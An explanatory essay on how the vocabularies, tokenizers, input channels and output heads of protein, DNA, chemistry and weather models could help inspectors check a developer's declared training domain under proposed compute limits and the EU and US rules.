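# Tokenizers, input channels and output heads as evidence of what a scientific AI model was trained on

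## Why would an inspector examine a model's inputs and outputs?

An AI model takes in data through its tokenizer or input channels and produces predictions through its output head. These parts differ between fields. A protein model reads and writes a few dozen symbols, a weather model takes in temperatures and wind speeds at points on a map grid, and a chatbot uses a list of perhaps a hundred thousand word pieces. The differences matter because some proposed limits on large AI training runs would exempt models built for a single scientific field. The field a developer names is the run's declared domain, and a run allowed on that basis is an exempt run. Someone then has to check the declaration, and the model's inputs and outputs are the easiest place to start.

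### How data gets in and predictions come out

A neural network is a long calculation with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. To set them, a training program feeds in some examples, measures the error in the network's predictions, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. It then repeats this with the next examples. By the end, the weights encode whatever regularities in the data helped improve the predictions.

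The calculation works only on numbers, so text or DNA needs converting first. A program called the tokenizer cuts the raw data into tokens (word pieces, bytes, amino acids) and replaces each with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. That number is only a label; token 17 is not "more" than token 16. The first layer of the network therefore uses it to look up a row in the embedding matrix, a table with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. The vectors then pass through the core, the stack of layers that combines information from different positions in the sequence. At the far end the output head gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

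p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A token outside the vocabulary gets no probability, so the vocabulary determines which symbols the model can write.

*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes a DNA model from the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California. Evo 2 predicts the next token of a DNA sequence, and its tokenizer treats each DNA letter as one byte. The review *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* compares this to a language model's training, with the next nucleotide in place of the next word.

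Most weather and physics models have no vocabulary because their data already consists of measurements. Each measured quantity, such as the temperature at one pressure level, is an input channel with a value at every grid point. The output head returns physical quantities, such as the same temperatures six hours later or the force on each atom in a molecule.

A model's vocabulary can affect even its size. DNABERT is a DNA model that copies the design of BERT, a language model from 2018. According to *Interpretable prediction of DNA replication origins in S. cerevisiae*, DNABERT has about 86 million parameters where the standard BERT has 110 million, because its smaller vocabulary needs a smaller embedding matrix. BERT's 30,000 or so word pieces, at 768 numbers each, take up some 23 million parameters, which roughly accounts for the difference.

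In a very large model, the input and output layers, which an inspector can read at a glance, are a tiny part of the whole. The biggest version of Evo 2 uses vectors of 8,192 numbers, so a table with one row for each of the 256 possible byte values would hold about 2.1 million parameters, roughly one in 19,000 of the model's 40.3 billion. Nearly everything the developer pays for is in the core, which looks much the same from field to field. Brixi and colleagues did choose an architecture whose performance on DNA improved faster with scale than that of the transformer, the usual design for language models, but nothing about its layers restricts them to DNA.

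### A ban with room for science

The clearest example of a rule that would need such an inspector is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as an extinction risk. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, measure training runs in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the individual additions and multiplications that a run performs. The draft sorts runs by that total:

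- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft bans training.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present at the site.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without asking. Sixteen H100s, the Nvidia chips that the draft uses as its yardstick, would take about a week to reach this line, and by the same reckoning about two years to reach the ban.

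A separate cap of 10²³ FLOP covers further training of models that already existed when the agreement took effect.

Under Article IV(4), the treaty's technical body may authorise carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and "other activities deemed safe" by its Director-General, though the United States and China could each veto a carve-out. A carve-out can allow a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under oversight, or create a presumption of approval for a run in the middle band. Article VIII restricts AI research but not application-specific work, and its examples of such work include drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling.

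Article VIII permits research on a topic but does not lift the ceiling on computation, so a materials scientist who wanted a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would still need a carve-out under Article IV(4). Article IV contains no test for whether a run is confined to its field. The closest is the condition in Article VIII that the work "does not advance general cognitive capabilities", which nobody can observe before training starts.

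All of this is still a proposal. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. They published the draft again in July 2026, in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and still wrote that the political will for it did not exist.

### Why the exemption is worth fighting over

If scientific models were all small, nobody would need a carve-out and the checking problem would hardly arise. Evo 2 shows that they are not. The usual estimate of training computation is

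FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition in the forward pass. The backward pass, which calculates the corrections, takes about twice as much computation, bringing the total to about six operations per parameter per token. With 40.3 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion tokens, that is about 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than double the threshold of the proposed ban. Brixi and colleagues give the same figure in their comparison of large models.

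The large version was trained on all 9.3 trillion tokens. It processed 6.6 trillion in stretches of 1,024 tokens, 1.1 trillion in stretches of 8,192, and the rest while the developers lengthened the stretches towards a million. The estimate ignores the extra compute that long stretches need, so it is if anything a little low. The smaller version, with 6.5 billion parameters, was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens. By the same formula, its training used about 9.4 × 10²² FLOP, which would have required approval but not a carve-out.

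Scientific and general models are thoroughly mixed when ranked by computation. The estimates below come from Brixi and colleagues, except the figure for the smaller Evo 2, which follows from the formula.

| Model | Main training data | Estimated FLOP | A new run of this size under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 1 | DNA | 1.26 × 10²² | Needs approval |
| Evo 2, smaller version | DNA | 9.4 × 10²² | Needs approval |
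| OLMo 2 Large | Text | 4.37 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
| xTrimo Large | Proteins | 6.00 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
| ESM 3 Large | Proteins | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Banned without a carve-out |
| Evo 2, larger version | DNA | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | Banned without a carve-out |
| DeepSeek V3 | Text | 3.28 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Llama 3.1 Large | Text | 3.64 × 10²⁵ | Banned |

Evo 2, a DNA model, used about two thirds as much computation as DeepSeek V3, a general-purpose language model that Scher and colleagues count as close to the state of the art in August 2025. An inspector who measured only the amount of computation could not tell which of the two was trained on DNA. Looking at the hardware would not help much either, because developers also train chatbots on the H100s used for Evo 2. The Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) reports that Evo 2 trained for several months on more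 than 2,000 of them.

A developer could therefore gain a lot from a false declaration. If it obtained a carve-out for a genome model of Evo 2's size and used the computation to train on text instead, it could produce a model in the same class as DeepSeek V3. The gain might also grow. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. They want to restrict research partly to stop that trend, but if it continued for even two years, the same amount of computation would achieve what takes nine times as much today.

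The developers who most need an exemption are also likely to be training the scientific models that most resemble chatbots internally. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation behind AI models, divides protein models into two kinds. Protein language models learn from biological sequences and can generate new ones, while specialised models, such as the structure predictor AlphaFold, predict particular properties. The top protein language models use about ten times as much training computation as the top specialised ones.

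### Two official rules that sort by kind of data

Governments have already written rules that treat models differently according to the data they handle, and the two best-known examples pull in opposite directions.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which models fall under the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can either generate language (as speech or as text, including computer code) or turn text into images or video. It singles out language because models use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and because it believes no other kind of data gives models such a wide range of abilities.

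The European Commission gives a model built for weather patterns or physical systems, trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, as an example of a model outside the rule. It passes the computation threshold but cannot generate text, speech or images on request. A model that only transcribes speech, also trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, meets the output criterion because it produces text, but the Commission would still exclude it if transcription is all it does competently. Conversely, a model that fails the criterion is covered if it turns out to be broadly capable. The criterion is therefore an initial test based on output, and a model's actual ability decides whether the rule applies. The Commission adds that the guidelines are not legally binding, although it will base its enforcement on them.

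In the United States, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower, because the government saw a particular danger in models that might help someone design a pathogen. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025).

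The European criterion would seem to exclude Evo 2 despite its size, because the model generates DNA and not language. Under the American order, Evo 2 would have exceeded the biological threshold more than twentyfold, while a language model trained with the same amount of computation would have stayed far below the general threshold. The incentive to misdescribe a model therefore depends on the rule. If biological models are exempt, a developer benefits from presenting a chatbot as one, but if they face more scrutiny, the developer of a biological model benefits from calling it something else.

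The two rules also call for different evidence. The Commission's criterion concerns what a model can produce, and the output head is fairly direct evidence of that. The American threshold concerned what went into the training, as does a claim that an exempt run is confined to one field. The tokenizer and output head are only circumstantial evidence of the training data. They show which symbols or quantities the model can handle, and the inspector has to infer from that what the developer trained it on.

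### What an inspector might be given

How good the inference can be depends on what the developer hands over.

The configuration and tokenizer files are the least intrusive material to examine. They are usually small, and an inspector can read both in an afternoon. The configuration records the number of layers, the length of the vectors and the size of the vocabulary, and the tokenizer file lists the tokens. By themselves, these files are only statements by the developer, who could supply files that do not belong to the run in question.

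An inspector who has the trained weights can check the files against the model itself. An embedding matrix needs a row for every token in use, so a matrix of 100,000 rows would cast doubt on a declared vocabulary of thirty symbols. The weights also carry traces of the data that shaped them during training.

Training code and data are stronger evidence still, because they bear directly on the claim about what the model was trained on. But their link to the training run is weak, since a collection of protein sequences on a disk does not prove that the chips processed those sequences and nothing else.

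Some inspectors may only be able to run the model, sending it inputs and reading its outputs. This is a good way to catch a skill the model should not have, but a much worse way to establish that a skill is absent, since the inspector may not have tried the right inputs.

On paper, the MIRI draft gives inspectors broad access. Under Article IV(2), a developer planning a training run above 10²² FLOP must report it in advance, with all training code, all training data and an estimate of the total computation. The developer must supply checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) on request, including the final model. Inspectors also check the code against a list of approved techniques. The run can be denied if the developer refuses them sufficient access to the data.

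Even with that much access, an inspector has reasons to look at a model's vocabulary. Scher and colleagues expect some training data to include health records, classified material and trade secrets, so the draft provides for supervised and logged access and bars inspectors from taking any data away. The data may also be too large for a person to read. The collection behind Evo 2 contains more than 8.8 trillion nucleotides, which only software can scan in full. Article IV(4) provides for "oversight" of carved-out runs above the ban but doesn't specify what that oversight includes. A less ambitious agreement than MIRI's would probably grant less access.

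In the EU, providers of general-purpose AI models must keep technical documentation on architecture and training data, and give it to the AI Office on request. A developer whose model falls outside the definition has no such obligation. An authority might therefore have little information about a model that its developer declares to be a weather model, because the documentation requirement depends on that declaration.

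### How much a matching interface proves

The tokenizer, vocabulary, input channels and output heads together form what can be called the interface signature of a model. The standard way to express how strongly such a signature supports a declaration is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(observation if the declaration is true) / P(observation if the declaration is false)

An inspector starts with an estimate of the odds that the developer is honest and multiplies it by this ratio to get the new odds. A ratio well above 1 supports the declaration, and a ratio well below 1 counts against it. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, even if the observation looks striking.

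The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an inspector thinks the odds are 9 to 1 that a declared protein model is genuine, then finds that its tokenizer file contains only amino acids. Suppose also that 95% of honest protein developers would show such a file. If only 1% of false declarers would, because the rest kept their ordinary text tokenizer, the likelihood ratio is 95 and the odds rise to 855 to 1. But if 90% of false declarers would show the same file, the ratio is about 1.06 and the odds rise only to 9.5 to 1.

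A mismatch is more informative. Suppose the inspector finds a vocabulary of 100,000 English word pieces, and that half of developers who declare falsely would have one, but only 2% of honest developers would, perhaps because they started from an existing language model. The ratio is 0.04 (2% divided by 50%), and the odds become nearly 3 to 1 against the declaration. That would justify demanding the weights and the data, though it would not prove the declaration false.

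The main difficulty is that developers who make false declarations can also read the inspection rule. Once they know that inspectors will open the tokenizer file, they may give their models the same inputs and outputs as an honest developer would. Inspectors will still catch careless developers and those who misunderstood the terms of their exemption. Against a determined developer, the check is useful only if the imitation makes the model much less useful for its hidden purpose or leaves evidence. This could happen if a model learns language badly when it receives it through an alphabet of amino acids, or if a core trained on text keeps recognisable traces after someone fits it with scientific inputs and outputs. If developers can imitate the interface without either problem, even a perfect protein vocabulary is almost no evidence of what the model was trained on.

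## What does the vocabulary of a protein, DNA or chemistry model show?

A vocabulary limits what a model can read and write, and therefore what its developer could have trained it on. Some scientific vocabularies have a few dozen entries and others have more than fifty thousand. An inspector learns more from which symbols are in the vocabulary, and whether someone could write English with them, than from its size.

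### Proteins: 33 tokens and nearly the whole alphabet

ESM-2 is a family of protein models that Meta's researchers released in 2022. Meta's *ESM-2* page on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish AI models, lists six sizes, from 8 million to 15 billion parameters. The models read a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid.

The vocabulary file is tiny. In the file listing on Hugging Face for the largest version, it takes up 93 bytes, next to weight files of nearly 10 gigabytes each. Protein Sequence Annotation's *PSALM-2 / vocab.txt*, a copy of the list that belongs to another protein model, is also exactly 93 bytes long. It has 33 entries:

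- twenty letters for the standard amino acids: A, C, D, E, F, G, H, I, K, L, M, N, P, Q, R, S, T, V, W and Y
- five further letters: B, O, U, X and Z
- a full stop and a hyphen
- six special tokens, for the start, the end, padding, an unknown symbol, a hidden position and an empty slot

U and O stand for two rare amino acids, B and Z are used when a laboratory cannot tell two similar ones apart, and X stands for an unknown one. The 25 letters are the whole alphabet except J. Meta's *FAPM / esm /constants.py*, an ESM source file that another project reuses, has the same letters and the same two punctuation marks.

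A model with one of the smallest vocabularies in use can spell almost any English word. The missing letter, J, makes up less than 0.2% of the letters in ordinary English. The vocabulary also lacks lower-case letters, digits and spaces, but a paragraph in capitals without spaces is still readable, though it takes many more tokens than the same paragraph in word pieces.

Hugging Face's *ESMC*, the documentation for a successor to ESM-2, includes a stock code example that feeds the sentence "Hello, my dog is cute" to the protein model. ESM-2's vocabulary has a token for the capital H but none for the other twenty characters, so a tokenizer with that vocabulary would turn all twenty into the unknown token. If the sentence were in capitals, only the comma and the four spaces would become unknown tokens.

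A slightly shorter list makes English much harder to encode. Facebook's *esmfold_v1 / vocab.txt*, the vocabulary of Meta's protein structure predictor ESMFold, has five special tokens and 21 letters, but no B, J, O, U or Z. Those five make up roughly an eighth of the letters in English text, mostly because of O and U.

Hugging Face's *ESM* explains that ESMFold uses ESM-2 as its stem and adds a head that predicts the folded structure. The stem learned from data written in 33 tokens, but ESMFold's vocabulary file lists 26. An inspector who read only that file would underestimate what the stem could have seen in training.

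Source code can mislead in the other direction. UTR-LM, a model of the untranslated ends of messenger RNA, uses code from Meta. The file *UTR_LM/esm/constants.py* contains a new four-letter alphabet (A, G, T and C), but also the old protein alphabet a few lines above it. An inspector would have to check which one the training program loads.

### ESM3's tracks and the protein models of 2026

ESM3, the protein model that narrowly exceeds the 10²⁴ FLOP line, has several vocabularies. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, 2025) calls them tracks. Each track describes the same protein, position by position, in a different way.

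| ESM3 track | What it records at each position | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | The amino acid | 29 |
| Structure | The shape of the surrounding backbone | 4,096, plus 4 special tokens |
| Secondary structure | Helix, strand and similar classes | 10 |
| Surface exposure | How much of the amino acid water can reach | 18 |
| Function keywords | Eight tokens that together encode keywords | 258 for each token |
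| Residue annotations | Labels from the InterPro protein database | 1,478 yes-or-no labels |

A seventh input takes atomic coordinates directly. ESM3 converts the tokens and labels into vectors and adds these vectors together before the first layer.

The sequence track contains every letter of the English alphabet except J and X. The structure track's tokens are numbers that refer to entries in a table of 4,096 learned vectors. For each position, a separate neural network compresses the arrangement of the 16 nearest amino acids (counting the one at the position itself) into a vector, and the token is the number of the closest vector in the table. The list of tokens doesn't show what token 2,000 means, so an inspector would also need that network and would have to run it on known proteins.

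ESM3 takes in some human language through function keywords, which are words that describe what a protein does. The tokenizer ignores their order and hashes them into eight numbers per position, which a small three-layer network can later translate back into keywords. ESM3 has therefore learned from written English, though in a form that cannot represent sentences.

A text developer has no obvious use for bins of surface exposure, so a full set of tracks is stronger evidence of protein work than an alphabet alone. It is still weaker evidence than it looks, because the developer can mask any track during training. A model with all seven inputs might have learned almost everything through one. The set of tracks can also change during a run. ESM3's largest version has an extra taxonomy track that its developers switched on only for the last 30,000 steps.

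The newest large protein model again uses a single alphabet. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* announces the open release of ESMC 6B, a six-billion-parameter model from a family trained on billions of protein sequences. The preprint dates from June 2026, and Hugging Face added the model to its software library in August. The documentation gives a vocabulary size of 64 and lists the token numbers for all twenty standard amino acids, which match ESM-2's. The token for a hidden position is still number 32, the last place on ESM-2's list, which suggests that nearly half of the 64 places are unused. ESMC adds one new symbol, a vertical bar that separates the chains of a multi-chain protein.

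Biohub released ESMFold2, a structure predictor built on ESMC. It accepts DNA and small molecules as well as proteins, and users enter each small molecule as a short chemical code. A model honestly labeled a "protein model" in 2026 may therefore accept inputs other than proteins.

### DNA words, molecules and genes

DNA needs only four letters, but a model that reads one letter at a time must process very long inputs. Shu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of genome language models in bioinformatics*, describe several ways to group letters into longer tokens. DNABERT slides a window of three to six letters along the sequence, so with a window of six, ACGTGCA becomes ACGTGC and CGTGCA. Each token repeats most of the one before, so the input stays about as long.

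Nucleotide Transformer, a family of DNA models, cuts the sequence into non-overlapping six-letter words, which makes the input about six times shorter. The four DNA letters can form 4⁶ = 4,096 such words. The first version adds the single letters A, C, G, T and N (N marks an unreadable position) and four special tokens, making 4,105 in total. Few sequences divide evenly by six, so the tokenizer needs the single letters to encode the leftovers at the end, which it would otherwise have to drop.

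Other developers derive the vocabulary from data. Byte-pair encoding, a text-compression method that most language models also use, starts from single letters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLen*, used a variant of this method to build DNA vocabularies of 2,048 to 5,120 tokens. DNA has no spaces between words, so ordinary merging often splits important sequences such as TAATTAA, to which a regulatory protein binds. Huang and colleagues therefore divided the human genome into slowly changing, neutral and fast-changing regions, learned a vocabulary from each, and favoured tokens from the slowly changing regions when they merged the vocabularies. With 5,120 tokens, their tokenizer kept 27.4% more known binding sequences whole than standard byte-pair encoding did.

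Chemists often write molecules as text in a notation called SMILES. Ethanol is CCO (two carbons and an oxygen, with the hydrogens left out), and aspirin is CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O, where the parentheses mark branches and the digits mark where a ring closes. MoLFormer, a SMILES model from IBM, has 2,362 tokens. A few dozen are bare atoms, bonds, parentheses and ring numbers. Nearly all the rest are atoms in square brackets with a particular charge, isotope or orientation.

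In single-cell models, a token can stand for a whole gene. Geneformer represents a cell by ranking its genes from most to least active relative to their usual levels, then processes the ranking like a sentence. Its first version has a vocabulary of about 25,000 human genes. scGPT takes gene names and a measure of each gene's activity as input, and its vocabulary has about 60,000 entries.

### What size reveals, and where it misleads

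With one row per token, the embedding matrix of the largest ESM-2 holds

33 × 5,120 = 168,960 parameters,

or about one in 89,000 of the model's 15 billion. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of the language model that OpenAI released in 2019, needs

50,257 × 1,600 = 80,411,200 parameters,

about 5% of its total. ESM-2 is some ten times larger than GPT-2 XL, yet its embedding matrix is 476 times smaller.

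An inspector who has the weights can compare such figures with the tokenizer file. A large vocabulary alone does not show that a model was trained on human language. ProtGPT2 is a protein model that copies the design of GPT-2 Large, and its embedding matrix has the same dimensions, 50,257 rows of 1,280 numbers. But its tokenizer file shows that its tokens are runs of amino acids, about four letters long on average, which byte-pair encoding picked out from protein sequences.

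Judging by size would also misclassify several other vocabularies. MuLan-Methyl, a DNA model in the survey by Shu and colleagues, has 25,000 tokens, close to BERT's roughly 30,000, and scGPT has more than GPT-2. Even an exact match in size may not indicate similar training data. ESM3's structure track and Nucleotide Transformer both have 4,096 ordinary entries, but ESM3's represent local protein shapes and Nucleotide Transformer's represent six-letter stretches of DNA.

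### Open and closed vocabularies

Whether a vocabulary is open, meaning that it can represent any string of text directly, is more informative than its size. GPT-2's vocabulary is open because it includes all 256 possible byte values, and computers store all text as bytes. Its tokenizer splits a word that isn't in the vocabulary into smaller pieces, down to single bytes if necessary. A tokenizer with a closed vocabulary drops an unfamiliar symbol or replaces it with the unknown token.

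| Model | Entries | One ordinary entry stands for | Direct use for English |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTR-LM | 4 letters, plus special tokens | One RNA letter | None |
| ESMFold | 26 | One amino acid | Poor: no B, J, O, U or Z |
| ESM-2 | 33 | One amino acid | Most words, in capitals |
| Evo 2 | 512 | One byte | Any text |
| MoLFormer | 2,362 | An atom, bond or other mark | Almost none |
| Nucleotide Transformer | 4,105 | Six DNA letters | None |
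| Geneformer | About 25,000 | One human gene | None |
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | A run of bytes | Any text |

The last column bears almost no relation to the second. Geneformer's list is some 750 times as long as ESM-2's and useless for writing. (A few human genes do have names that are English words, among them CAT, MET, REST and IMPACT, but nobody will get far with those.)

ESM-2's vocabulary is closed by the definition, since it cannot represent a lower-case letter or a J, but this would be only a small obstacle to someone who wanted to train on English. An inspector therefore learns little from a closed vocabulary without checking what its symbols can spell. For a long learned list such as ProtGPT2's, the inspector should check the single characters at the bottom of the list as well as the merged pieces. If all 256 bytes are among them, the vocabulary is open, no matter how biological the other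 fifty thousand entries look.

A developer could re-encode text even in UTR-LM's four-letter alphabet, though the text would become much longer. A narrow alphabet does rule out plain text in the training data, and leaving plain text undeclared is the easiest way to make a false declaration.

### Evo 2: a DNA model that accepts any text

Evo 2 is the hardest case for an inspector because it is a real scientific model with an open vocabulary and is large enough to need a carve-out. Taykhoom's *Evo2-7B-8K* describes a conversion of the smaller Evo 2 for Hugging Face's software that reproduces the original's internal values exactly. Each of the 512 vocabulary entries has a vector of 4,096 numbers, so the embedding matrix holds about 2.1 million parameters. A byte has 256 possible values, so at least half of the entries never correspond to any input.

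Each token number is the value of a byte, so the letters ACGT become 65, 67, 71 and 84, and the word "Once" becomes 79, 110, 99 and 101. The page for the conversion shows the stock prompt "Once upon a time,", which Hugging Face uses for text generators of every kind. The tokenizer would turn that prompt into 17 valid tokens.

NVIDIA's *Tokenizer*, the documentation of the company's own code for Evo 2, also describes a function that accepts any string that is not too long, without checking whether the letters are DNA. An optional step, off by default, repairs garbled characters in ordinary text, which is no use for a genome. The code reads the type of tokenizer and the location of any vocabulary file from a separate settings object, so an inspector who saw only the code would not know which vocabulary the run had used.

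Brixi and colleagues trained a DNA model on several symbols beyond the four standard letters. For the first three trillion tokens of training, lower-case letters marked repetitive stretches of DNA, though the model always had to predict the upper-case letter. The symbol @ joined nearby pieces of the same stretch of DNA, and # joined pieces of the same genome whose distance apart was uncertain.

They also wrote taxonomic tags into the data in the later phase of training, when they were lengthening the model's context. A tag spells out an organism's classification from domain to species. The one for the bacterium *E. coli* reads

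`D__BACTERIA;P__PSEUDOMONADOTA;C__GAMMAPROTEOBACTERIA;O__ENTEROBACTERALES;F__ENTEROBACTERIACEAE;G__ESCHERICHIA;S__ESCHERICHIA`

with a vertical bar at each end. That is 126 tokens, and it uses 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet. In the genomes of bacteria and archaea, a tag appears every 131,000 letters or so, which makes tags about one token in a thousand there. For a collection made up mainly of viruses that infect bacteria, every sequence starts with one.

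The tags identify the organism whose DNA comes next, so that the model can adjust its predictions. The developers did not want Evo 2 to produce the tags, so they excluded its errors on them from training, as they did for @ and #.

An honest DNA developer can therefore have a good reason to put words in the training data, so finding capital letters other than A, C, G and T there would not prove fraud. ESM3's separate taxonomy track suggests that Brixi and colleagues could have used a closed vocabulary. But the Evo 2 data includes 113,379 representative genomes of bacteria and archaea, one per species. A token for each species would make the vocabulary as large as a chatbot's, and with the larger Evo 2's vectors of 8,192 numbers it would take up about 930 million parameters. The byte-level version needs about 4.2 million if it has the same 512 rows. Using tokens only for broader groups would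 require far fewer of them but lose some detail.

### What the output head adds

At every position, the output head gives one score for each vocabulary entry: 33 in ESM-2, 64 in ESMC and 512 in the smaller Evo 2 model. Hayes describes a separate set of scores for every ESM3 track except the atomic coordinates. An inspector can check the declared vocabulary size against the number of scores as well as the number of rows in the embedding matrix.

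The resulting probabilities can be concentrated on a small part of the vocabulary. A DNA model should give a comma almost no probability, even if its vocabulary includes one. Taykhoom's example code for generating DNA with Evo 2 picks only from the four most probable of 512 tokens. An inspector who can run a model could look at these probabilities directly, and they are better evidence of what it has learned than the vocabulary is.

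Training objectives come in two main kinds. ESM-2 and ESMC learn to predict masked (hidden) tokens from the sequence on both sides, while Evo 2, like GPT-2, learns to predict the next token from those before it. Chatbots nearly always come from next-token training, so a masked objective makes it somewhat less likely that a model is a hidden chatbot.

A model's training objective is not strong evidence either way of whether it was trained on scientific data. It reflects what the developer wants to do with the model more than which field the data comes from. BERT learned from English text by filling in masked words, and ESM3, a protein model, is also a masked model. According to its developer, EvolutionaryScale, ESM3 generates new proteins by filling in masked positions a few at a time until none remain, which a text model could also do. Evo 2 and ProtGPT2 predict the next token, and their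 training data is entirely scientific.

Heads are also easy to replace. The Hugging Face library offers ESM-2 with a head that predicts masked tokens or one that classifies whole proteins, and ESMFold adds a structure predictor to ESM-2. The head an inspector finds shows how the model was last used, but most of the training may have used a different head.

### Which inferences hold up

A narrow, closed vocabulary supports the firmest conclusion. If a training run used Nucleotide Transformer's vocabulary from start to finish, the developer did not train on plain English in that run, because the tokenizer could not encode it. The condition matters because a model's vocabulary file can differ from the vocabulary of its core, as in ESMFold, which has a 26-entry file and a 33-token core. Counting the rows in the embedding matrix helps to confirm that a file belongs to a model, but it does not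 rule out that the core once had a different embedding matrix.

A learned vocabulary, unlike an alphabet, is also evidence about data, because its tokens are the frequent patterns that a merging program found in a collection of real sequences. A list full of pieces like TAATTAA came from DNA, and a list with "ing" and "tion" came from English. This identifies only the data used to build the tokenizer. A developer can train the model on a different collection, and some honest scientific developers start from a language model and keep its word pieces.

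A vocabulary doesn't show what the developer left out of the training data. Evo 2's tokenizer can represent the genome of any virus, but Brixi and colleagues deliberately excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The gap appeared only when they ran the model, which predicted those genomes badly and gave scores that had no correlation with how well mutated proteins from human viruses function. A vocabulary also doesn't show how much of each kind of data the model was trained on. Evo 2's 512 entries would be the same if tags made up a thousandth of the data or if half of it were ordinary prose.

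For a byte-level vocabulary, the likelihood ratio may even fall below 1. A developer who secretly wants to train on text has more reason to choose one than an honest DNA developer does, because it handles English with no extra work and Evo 2 is a respectable precedent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of false declarers choose a byte-level vocabulary but only 10% of honest DNA developers do, with the rest preferring single letters or DNA words. The ratio is then 0.25, and odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the declaration fall to a little over 2 to 1. That would still be a poor ground for refusing an exemption, since the same reasoning would have counted against the Arc Institute, which had trained on exactly what it declared.

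## What do the input channels and output heads of weather and physics models show?

A weather model has no vocabulary, but an inspector can still examine what the developer says each channel carries, how the training program scored the predictions, and how the core connects one place to another. A developer who wanted to hide a language model could easily copy the channels, but some core designs would be much harder to copy.

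### GraphCast, step by step

Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in *Science* in 2023, is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows the format clearly and Google's current weather models descend from it. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, divide the Earth's surface into a grid with a point every quarter of a degree. That gives 721 rows from pole to pole and 1,440 columns around the globe, or 1,038,240 points. Each point has 5 surface variables: temperature, two components of wind, sea-level pressure and rainfall. It also has 6 atmospheric variables (temperature, humidity, three components of wind, and geopotential, which indicates the height of a pressure level) at each of 37 pressure levels. The total is

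5 + 6 × 37 = 227 channels.

A forecast then takes four steps:

1. The program takes two states of the weather, the current one and the one from six hours earlier, and rescales every channel to an average of zero and a standard spread. It adds facts that need no forecasting, such as incoming sunlight, the time of day and whether the point is on land. Each grid point now has 474 input numbers.
2. An encoder passes this information from the grid to a mesh of 40,962 nodes, spaced almost evenly around the globe. The mesh starts as a 20-sided solid, and the program splits each triangle into four, six times over.
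3. In each of 16 layers, every node combines its own values with those of the nodes it has links to. The mesh keeps the long links from its coarser versions, so information can cross an ocean in a few layers.
4. A decoder returns to the grid and produces 227 numbers per point, the predicted changes over the next six hours. Adding them to the current state gives the next one.

For a ten-day forecast, the program feeds the output back in and repeats the process 40 times.

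In training, the program compares each prediction with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). For one forecast step, the error is

error = average over grid points i of [ a_i × Σ_j s_j w_j (predicted_ij − actual_ij)² ]

where j runs over the 227 channels. The factor s_j puts the channels on a common scale, and w_j sets how much each one matters. The factor a_i is the area that a grid point represents. It is roughly proportional to the cosine of the latitude, because the columns of the grid converge towards the poles. A third of the rows lie beyond 60° north or south, but they account for only about 13% of the Earth's surface and therefore of the weight.

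### The forecasting models of 2026

ECMWF ran GraphCast and Microsoft's Aurora as experiments alongside its own AI system, AIFS, until it introduced version 2 of AIFS in May 2026. The table counts the weather fields at one moment and leaves out fixed inputs such as the land-sea mask.

| Model | Fields in | Fields out | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 227 | 227 | Graph network on a mesh of the globe |
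| AIFS ENS v2 | 91 | 119 | Transformer with a sliding window |
| Aurora, original version | 69 | 69 | Transformer on patches of the grid |
| WeatherNext 3 | 90, plus 11 satellite channels | 94, plus satellite, rainfall, station and cyclone outputs | Graph transformer on a mesh of the globe |

AIFS ENS produces 51 alternative forecasts four times a day. According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2*, it predicts the usual winds and temperatures, as well as soil moisture, snow cover and, since May, ocean waves. It outputs 28 fields that it does not take as input, including rainfall, cloud cover and sunlight at the ground.

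Aurora's original format has four surface variables and five atmospheric ones at 13 pressure levels. Version 1.5 adds 22 more variables. Microsoft's *Aurora Forecasting* lists 21 of these as outputs and one as an input, while the catalogue entry, Microsoft's *Aurora 1.5*, lists all 22 as outputs. Nobody had a motive to mislead here, so an inspector should expect small discrepancies even in honest paperwork and count the channels in the model itself.

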